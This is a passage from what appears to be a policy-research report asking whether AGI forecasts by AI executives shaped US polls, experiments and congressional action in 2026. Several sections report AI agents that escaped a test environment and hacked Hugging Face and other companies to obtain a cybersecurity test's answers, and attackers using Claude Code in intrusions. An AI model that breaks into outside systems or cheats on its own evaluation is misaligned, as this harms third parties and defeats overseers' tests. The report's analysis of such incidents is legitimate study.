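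The descriptions also contained claims that a company might make. Respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow "within months or even weeks". Even after reading this, few respondents agreed that superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI.

### What the 2026 polls found

Recent polls mostly ask whether AI is developing too fast, not when AGI will arrive. Someone could think that AGI is fifty years away and still want companies to slow down because of deepfakes. The table compares the 2023 AIMS result with polls from 2026. The Fox News figures come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Economist/YouGov result comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The others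 come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on its poll with the research center NORC.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | Not given |
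| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not given |

In every 2026 poll, a majority said AI was advancing too fast, but the table doesn't show that concern grew during the year. Pew's February poll counted 16% of people as unsure. Excluding them, 75% said "too fast", compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll eight months later. The difference may only reflect how each pollster treated undecided people.

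Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked the same question in March and September 2026. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, and Amodei called for labs to pace frontier development. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that warnings from inside the industry had revived an old debate about whether AI could escape human control. At the end of September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the question was about daily life, and people could become more afraid of superintelligence without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

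In the same poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none.

People may distrust executives and still believe some of what they say. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that most Americans in a Politico poll from the same month accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. One possible reason is that a warning about one's own product sounds less like advertising than a promise does. People may also have been afraid already and agreed with the executives for that reason.

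Poll questions about regulation are most informative when they mention a trade-off. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

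Most Democrats, independents and Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania in February and March 2026. Overall, 65% of respondents held this view. In a spring poll by Fox News, 77% of voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent, including 84% of those over 65 and 69% of those under 30.

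Many of the same people doubt that the government will regulate AI well. According to RealClearPolling, 39% of voters were confident in 2023 that Washington could properly regulate AI, and 36% were in 2026. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found similar skepticism in most groups, although Republicans were divided.

Large majorities can also depend on the question's wording. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so some of the support must come from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. The survey also found that 63% favored banning AGI that is smarter than humans, but this doesn't measure support for Bernie Sanders's superintelligence ban, which includes a new federal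 department and prison sentences. In October 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a newer Bryson Gillette poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### The experiment on AGI dates

The Sentience Institute argued that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation. Menon and Zhang tested a similar idea about jobs in an article in *The Journal of Politics*. According to UC Merced's announcement of the article, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group read no forecast.

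The texts described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. They also said how worried they were about losing work and rated policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

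Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which concerns how an event's distance in time affects people's judgments. People who read "2026" were generally no more worried than those who read "2060" and wanted no more protection, although both differences would be expected if a closer danger feels more real. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found that reading a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change which policies people supported.

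UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about their jobs, which doesn't match the article's abstract. It also reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found that date more believable. This doesn't prove that distant dates worry people more than near ones, because one group can differ significantly from the control group while another falls just short, even if the two groups barely differ from each other.

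The release calls the combined effect on concern "modest". If the four groups were about equal, each had 610 people. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference between two groups that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was about

2.8 × √(2/610) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations. For a policy that half of people support, that is about eight percentage points. Combining the three forecast groups lowers the threshold to about 0.13 standard deviations, which may be why an effect on concern appeared only then. A single forecast is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, but a four-point rise in support for retraining could easily have gone unnoticed, and four points can matter in politics.

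The experiment's timing also matters. In March 2024 the earliest date was two years away, and the AIMS survey suggests that many Americans already expected AGI by then, so the 2026 date was not news to them. Participants also judged the forecast by the chatbots of early 2024. Someone who has since used more capable models might take a forecast for 2028 more seriously.

Participants read a single text once and answered immediately. The forecasts came from unnamed experts rather than from Altman or Amodei, and they concerned jobs, so the results don't show whether an early date would increase support for banning superintelligence or testing models before release. But Sanders cares most about the jobs question, and on this evidence he lost little public support by leaving the date for AGI out of his data center bill.

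### Experiments with other messages about AI

Messages about what AI might do have had clearer effects than messages about when it might do it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that the industry's warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Lennard repeated the criticism in September 2026 in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

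Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. The control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

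The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

The results on distraction were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for having registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, since a few would probably look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the probability of a result this large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines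 made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence, which shows no consistent distraction rather than no distraction at all. The ratings also can't fully answer the critics, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition.

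Longer texts can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education. Others read a matching article on its risks in those areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the one on benefits raised it by 0.24.

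The effects on support for regulation were much smaller. The negative article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the positive article had no significant effect. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not do the same in the control group, which had no article to read. The treatment groups may therefore have contained more careful readers, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

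The length of a message probably affects how much it changes people's opinions. When Bingaman and colleagues tested single sentences in 2021, 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a positive sentence and 55% of those who read one that mentioned the end of humanity. Menon and Zhang also tested a small change, since their three texts described the same jobs disappearing and differed only in the year.

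### Why worried people can ignore a date

Polls measure how concerned people are, while an experiment measures how much one more message changes their concern. If years of news, films and conversations have already made someone anxious, one more message may not make them more anxious.

Small effects could also add up. Suppose an article moved a reader's concern by 0.05 standard deviations, well below what Menon and Zhang could detect. If none of the effect wore off, twelve such articles in a year would move it by 0.6, a large change. But the effects of single messages often wear off, and none of these experiments shows how long theirs lasted.

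A small study at Harvard University, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), gives some evidence on repeated exposure. It surveyed the audience at a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

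| How much people had heard before | Number | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

People who had heard the arguments before changed their minds less, as we would expect if the first exposure matters most. However, their initial estimates were similar to those of people new to the arguments. If exposure had steadily raised concern over the years, their estimates should have started higher. The study is weak evidence either way because the audience chose to attend, there was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

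Distrust could also weaken a forecast's effect. In 2023 only 23% of Americans trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the AIMS results. Someone who distrusts the companies might hear "AGI by 2029" as a sales pitch. This can't be the main reason for Menon and Zhang's result, though, since their texts credited the forecasts to experts. Participants may have doubted the dates themselves. In the Bryson Gillette survey, respondents trusted university researchers more than most other sources on AI safety, so a date from a university might have more effect than one from a company.

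Many people also judge AI by their own experience with it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, compared with 46% of people who didn't use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) could separate these explanations in *Rage Against the Machine?* because they ran an experiment, with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Using generative AI made participants more positive about it and more supportive of progressive social policy, but did not make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk. Menon and Zhang, by contrast, found slightly more worry and no change in policy views. Fear of losing a job and support for a safety net therefore don't have to rise together, so a politician who raises that fear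 cannot count on gaining support for a safety net.

Using AI doesn't always reassure people, however. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found that workers who used AI heavily took the risk to their own jobs more seriously than light users did. It attributed this to their familiarity with AI. Unlike the British experiment, this study compared people who chose how much to use AI, and heavy users may have jobs that AI can do more easily.

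People worried about AI also have no clear party line to follow. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarizing. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that this could change depending on who people expect will gain and lose from AI. Voters who have not heard which party favors retraining or a basic income may worry more after reading a forecast but have no reason to change their opinion of either policy.

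Researchers could learn more by tracking opinion daily. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a system that collects new answers from American adults every day and publishes the data. If Altman gave a new date for AGI, a researcher could compare answers from that week with those from the week before to measure the effect of a real statement and its press coverage. But companies often make forecasts when they release a model, so it would be hard to tell whether people were reacting to the forecast or to the model.

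### How public opinion reaches legislators

Legislators learn what voters think from news reports, their own pollsters, letters and calls to their offices, and elections, including local votes on data centers. Campaign groups also select polls for them. Public Citizen, which later became one of the nonprofits suing the labs, gathered results that support regulation in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The memo includes a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group concerned with AI's dangers, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves.

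The memo's less convenient results include an Ipsos poll from March 2026, in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with AI's advances. A staff member could quote either figure accurately, but the two could give a legislator very different impressions of the public's mood.

There is little evidence on how often legislators cite such polls. Sanders's data center bill and Ursula von der Leyen's 2026 speech both cited executives' statements, perhaps because a company can dismiss worried voters as uninformed more easily than it can dismiss its own chief executive.

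Legislators can respond to the public without citing a poll. Schiff's earlier finding that congressional attention followed social media discussion of AI's economic effects suggests that some do. Legislators are also members of the public. The Sentience Institute suggested that policymakers' AGI timelines might be short for the same reasons as everyone else's. If so, a senator could expect AGI soon without having got the idea from a company.

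The public's priorities for AI policy also differ from what Congress has tended to discuss. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders reported that slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Yet most members of Congress who talk about AI talk about China. A legislator who wanted to follow the polls would spend more time on jobs and human control, and could do so without taking a position on when AGI will arrive.

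## Other causes of political attention

Since 2023, AI company leaders have forecast AGI more often and more confidently, and Congress has paid more attention to AI. The forecasts may have persuaded legislators. But in the same years, companies released far more capable models, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and voters began to blame data centers for their electricity bills. Any of these could have put AI on the policy agenda even without the forecasts.

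### What Congress responded to

Forecasts are now so common that almost any bill will come soon after one. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Demis Hassabis had published an essay nine days earlier saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. The essay is unlikely to have caused the bill, because there was a more likely cause two days before the bill was introduced, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked another company.

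A better test is to start with the forecasts and events, and look for what members of Congress did that referred to them.

| When | What happened | Kind | What members of Congress did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 to Mar 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Releases | Held Altman's first hearing, May 2023 |
| Jan 2025 | Altman forecast AGI before January 2029 | Forecast | No known act, though a witness quoted executives' forecasts in May |
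| Sept 16, 2025 | Parents testified that ChatGPT threatened young users | Reported harm | Josh Hawley demanded documents two days later |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei, Hassabis and Musk gave new dates | Forecasts | Sanders quoted Amodei's essay in a speech and a bill |
| Apr 7, 2026 | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview | Demonstrated ability | 35 House members wrote to the White House on May 13 |
| July 14, 2026 | Hassabis published his essay | Forecast | No known act |
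| July 16 to 21, 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the hack | Incident | Introduced a bill, sent at least six letters, opened an investigation and held a hearing |
| Sept 3, 2026 | Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived | Claim about AGI | Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the same model without mentioning AGI |
| Early Sept 2026 | Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction | Dated warning | Hawley cited the warning that week |

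Releases, harms and incidents mostly drew formal responses within weeks, but forecasts of AGI drew few identifiable ones. Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centers when he quoted Amodei's essay. The one warning that drew a quick response was about extinction and came from researchers.

The comparison favors sudden events because a forecast that changed a senator's mind over two years would leave no response that can be dated, while a break-in gives members an immediate reason to write a letter. The harm also doesn't have to involve advanced AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported Hawley's 2025 demand, which was about chatbots and children.

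State laws also draw political attention to AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (June 2026) described a "familiar pattern" in which a lab releases an alarming model, officials scramble to respond, states advance AI laws, and Congress then tries to write a federal standard. Companies that face different rules in California, New York and Illinois have good reason to lobby for a single federal law, whether or not anyone in Congress thinks AGI is near.

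The same newsletter traced a Senate bill on military AI to a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's models in classified work. At least two other senators had introduced similar bills after that fight.

### The Mythos letter

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. A group of 35 House members (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on May 13 to ask for a plan to handle the large number of discoveries. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signatories, perhaps because Axios saw the letter before the last three had signed.

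The members based their case on what the model could already do. In their letter (Rep. Latta's office, 2026), they wrote that agencies must respond quickly to important new capabilities "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". A member who expected AGI by 2027 and one who thought the idea absurd could both sign it. The members did expect further progress, and they asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in what AI could do, including in AI research itself, without saying when those jumps would come.

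The members still credited the main claims to a company, Anthropic. Their footnotes cited its publications, OpenAI's, and two papers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Anthropic had therefore influenced what they asked for, but by describing an existing model rather than forecasting a future one. Software makers can test whether a reported flaw is real without the wait that a forecast for 2027 requires.

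Others in Congress made similar requests. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a June 3 letter that named Mythos and asked the Treasury how it was protecting banks. In a letter on the Senate Democrats' website, a senator asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan by July 1 on AI-enabled hacking.

The May letter's effect is harder to determine. Axios reported that the White House was already considering executive action, which internal disagreements and Trump's trip to China had delayed. Trump signed an order on June 2, and in July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. Gold Eagle resembles the members' first request, but they had wanted Homeland Security to lead it, and the administration chose the Treasury. The administration may have been responding to Mythos directly, as the members were.

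### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists three major bills on frontier AI from that month, but the Hugging Face intrusion may not have caused all three.

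Senator Mark Warner introduced the first bill, which would set up testing before release, on the day of OpenAI's admission. His office is very unlikely to have written it that day. Warner introduced three other AI bills in July with bill numbers close to this one's, which suggests that he had prepared them earlier as a package.

The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, three from each party, published a discussion draft of the bill on June 4, six weeks before anyone outside the companies knew of the intrusion.

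Only the AI Kill Switch Act looks like a direct response to the OpenAI incident. Lieu's office announced the bill as following the incident, and it addresses the problem the incident raised, whether a developer can stop its own system. But two days is very little time to write a bill that gives a federal department emergency powers. The sponsors may already have had a draft, in which case the intrusion affected the bill's timing more than its content.

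A letter to OpenAI is clearer evidence that political attention can have causes other than AGI forecasts. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In the July 31 letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they asked the company for a briefing on how it secured and monitored its tests. They cited no forecast and didn't mention AGI.

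Twenty-nine House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on August 10, and Rep. Greg Casar's office published them (2026). The Democrats asked whether the company would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself before it had better safeguards, but they did not ask when AGI might arrive. OpenAI replied on August 31, and Casar called the answer "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs.

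Also on August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They cited the hacks first, then wrote that AI chief executives had predicted unemployment unseen since the Great Depression. If they meant Amodei's range of 10 to 20%, only the part above about 15% fits that description, since US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020. Their request did cite a company forecast, but as a second reason for hearings they already wanted.

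Hawley said he had invited Altman to his Senate subcommittee's hearing on September 30 and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

Members of Congress used the intrusion to argue for different measures. Hawley wanted companies to be liable for the damage their agents cause. Blumenthal said in a letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026) that it showed the need for the independent audits in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in 2025. Sanders cited it when he asked three chief executives to pause development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. Hugging Face had contained the attack with the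 help of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nvidia, which sells chips that run such models, cited this as evidence that defenders need open models.

### China

Rivalry with China gave Congress a reason to care about AI before AI companies had made most of their forecasts that included dates. The House created its committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, and that committee later heard Jack Clark's forecast of powerful AI.

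A short AGI timeline can support either faster or slower development, depending on whether a legislator fears China or the technology more.

Senators at the September hearing disagreed about China, though they were discussing the same American failure. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that limits would put the US at a disadvantage if China didn't adopt them. But Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate without restraint (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His argument matters because much of the case against slowing down assumes that China would not restrain its own developers.

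Ernst had also reacted to an earlier incident. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Ernst and Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, then asked a federal cyber official to work with Congress on the threat, in a letter that Hassan's office published. That incident was easy to treat as part of the rivalry with China because a foreign adversary had directed the AI. The later incident, in which agents attacked a company to cheat on an American test, is much harder to blame on China.

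### Jobs, electricity bills and data centers

House Democrats met to discuss AI in July 2026, and a senior aide told Guggenheim that the main subjects were "jobs, energy and child safety". Voters can raise all three with their representative without having heard of AGI.

Many Democrats also preferred to wait until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House, to publish a bill on frontier AI. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is only a year or two away, since waiting would use up much of that time. They may have preferred a late law to a weak one, but most people who feared an imminent emergency would at least have wanted a draft ready.

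Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. In June, Monterey Park, California, became the first US city to ban them permanently by popular vote, with 86% in favor. That same month, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, called for a freeze on building data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

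*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data center development and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door he knocked on. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) similarly describes concern about electricity costs, land use and local control.

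Data centers also mattered in statewide races. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost Texas $3.3 billion. The case for his proposal rests on how much tax the companies pay, and would be just as strong if AI stopped improving.

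However, AGI forecasts may have contributed to opposition to data centers without changing any voter's view of AI. Companies build so many data centers partly because they expect much more capable models. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that Meta should build capacity early in case superintelligence came soon, and Altman used AGI to argue for more power and chips. If such forecasts helped persuade investors to fund a data center that its neighbors later voted against, the forecasts contributed to that vote.

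To test this, a researcher would have to estimate how many data centers companies would have built without the forecasts. Companies would have built some anyway to meet existing demand for streaming, social media and chatbots.

### Lobbying and advocacy

Organized groups have tried both to strengthen and to weaken legislators' fear of advanced AI. In 2023, Politico reported that philanthropic money paid the salaries of a network of AI advisers in Washington. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. A staff member who already worries about those risks may put a chief executive's forecast in a senator's speech. The staff member's beliefs would then explain why the speech includes the forecast.

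By 2024, according to Politico, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict AI safety rules that included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to humanity and that such rules would give China the lead. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He told Politico that requiring licenses for frontier AI was "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become "much more realistic" about the danger.

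Some legislators turned against Altman's 2023 proposal for AI licenses more than a year before he publicly did, when he told the Senate that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous". He and other executives were still forecasting very powerful AI when those legislators turned against the proposal.

Lieu's views also changed. In 2023 he said that frontier AI "freaked" him out, and he called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the task force, he was unconvinced by arguments for a crackdown. He said that being scared was not enough for legislation and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". In May 2026 he signed the Mythos letter, and in July he introduced the Kill Switch Act.

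Lobbying may explain why he became less worried, since he did so during the industry's campaign. But his later actions match the standard he set in 2024. Mythos and the intrusion presented him with specific threats, which a forecast date for AGI had not. If he had been responding to forecasts, he should have grown more concerned between 2023 and 2024, as executives kept making them.

The companies don't all lobby for the same rules. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported the AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected to it and preferred something closer to an Illinois bill. Leaders of both companies say AGI is close, so that forecast alone doesn't determine which rules a company will accept.

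Campaign groups, including Public Citizen, were also quick to use the intrusion. They told Congress not to treat it as an "isolated anomaly" and argued that private companies should not run such risky tests without enforceable safety standards. Guggenheim noted that newer groups such as Control AI, which warns about superintelligence, were introducing policymakers to ideas that would have seemed outlandish a year earlier. Such a briefing might make a member of Congress worry about superintelligence even if they had never read anything by Altman or Amodei.

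AI companies and investors also spend money on elections through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Casar told Politico that Democrats "cannot let the AI money silence us". If the money does silence members, the main evidence would be speeches they decided not to give, which no search of official records could find. Researchers could check whether members stopped sponsoring AI bills after such a group entered their race, while similar members continued.

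Money and access do not guarantee that AI executives' policy proposals will succeed. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out that these sweeping proposals reach a Congress that has often stalled on technology policy and faces heavy lobbying and growing demands from constituents.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) said three people with knowledge of the effort had described it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

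The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess the labs. The labs could pay them, but the payment couldn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

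Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a license. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill didn't mention the harm of failing to block it. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and would not let the department set or update safety standards.

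The last restriction fits badly with Anthropic's forecasts. In June, Amodei had written that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace", called for mandatory testing and said that stricter rules might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. If so, any law passed now could be out of date within a year or two, and under Anthropic's bill only Congress could strengthen it. If Anthropic had based the bill on its own forecasts, it would presumably have let a regulator act faster.

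Anthropic had other reasons to limit the government's power. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, and the administration had imposed export controls on its latest models and lifted them only around the end of June. Hashim thought the company was now mainly protecting itself. But he praised its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research, which reflect its stated fears.

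After safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the company said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic had to answer the criticism only because someone leaked the draft.

The leak lets researchers compare later bills with a company's preferred wording, which they rarely have before Congress acts. Matching thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would be poor evidence of copying because those figures closely follow California's law. A federal bill containing the unusual instructions to the court would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic's text had reached the drafters.

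### How forecasts can change what an incident means

The strongest argument that forecasts still matter is that they affect how people interpret events. Without expectations about future AI, a legislator might have seen the Hugging Face intrusion as a computer crime or careless testing. Casar and his colleagues called the hacks a possible "canary in the coal mine". At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, called recent incidents "our warning shots". Both phrases imply a forecast that something worse is coming.

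Although the subcommittee had called the hearing because of an incident, Hobbhahn also told the senators that labs could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. OpenAI's own goal is March 2028, well within that period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, testified beside him about AIs that build other AIs.

Hawley's investigation is the strongest example. He treated the hack and the warnings about AI as parts of one problem. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted his letter to Altman, in which he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. CyberScoop quoted him as saying he would investigate the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

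Employees' warnings about the dangers of AI had reached other members of Congress too. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a resigning Anthropic researcher had "jolted awake" some lawmakers by saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These warnings gave no date for AGI, so they are only indirect evidence for the influence of executives' forecasts. Hawley had said in 2024 that insiders without a stake in a "rosy picture" were more credible than executives.

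The timing of Hawley's words might also be a coincidence. The intrusion happened in July and he opened his investigation in September, but he was responding to new facts as well as new warnings. In late August, outside investigators published their findings, and OpenAI released a report from which Hawley said it had "redacted many important details". Researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts that agents had left on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal wrote to Altman about these discoveries that same week without mentioning extinction, which shows that the new facts were enough to prompt a senator to write.

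Drafts or emails from Hawley's office could show whether his staff had decided to investigate before the Anthropic researchers spoke. If the staff had already decided, the researchers' warnings changed how he described the investigation but not whether he opened it.

Researchers could also compare members who had heard a company forecast with those who had not. Four of the fourteen members who spoke at Clark's 2025 hearing (29%) later signed the Mythos letter, compared with about 7% of the rest of the House. This difference may have other causes, because the fourteen had joined a committee that studies technology and China, and one of the four signers, Ro Khanna, represents part of Silicon Valley. Of the three members who accepted Clark's claim that powerful AI was close, only Moran signed, compared with three of the other eleven, but these groups are far too small to show a difference.

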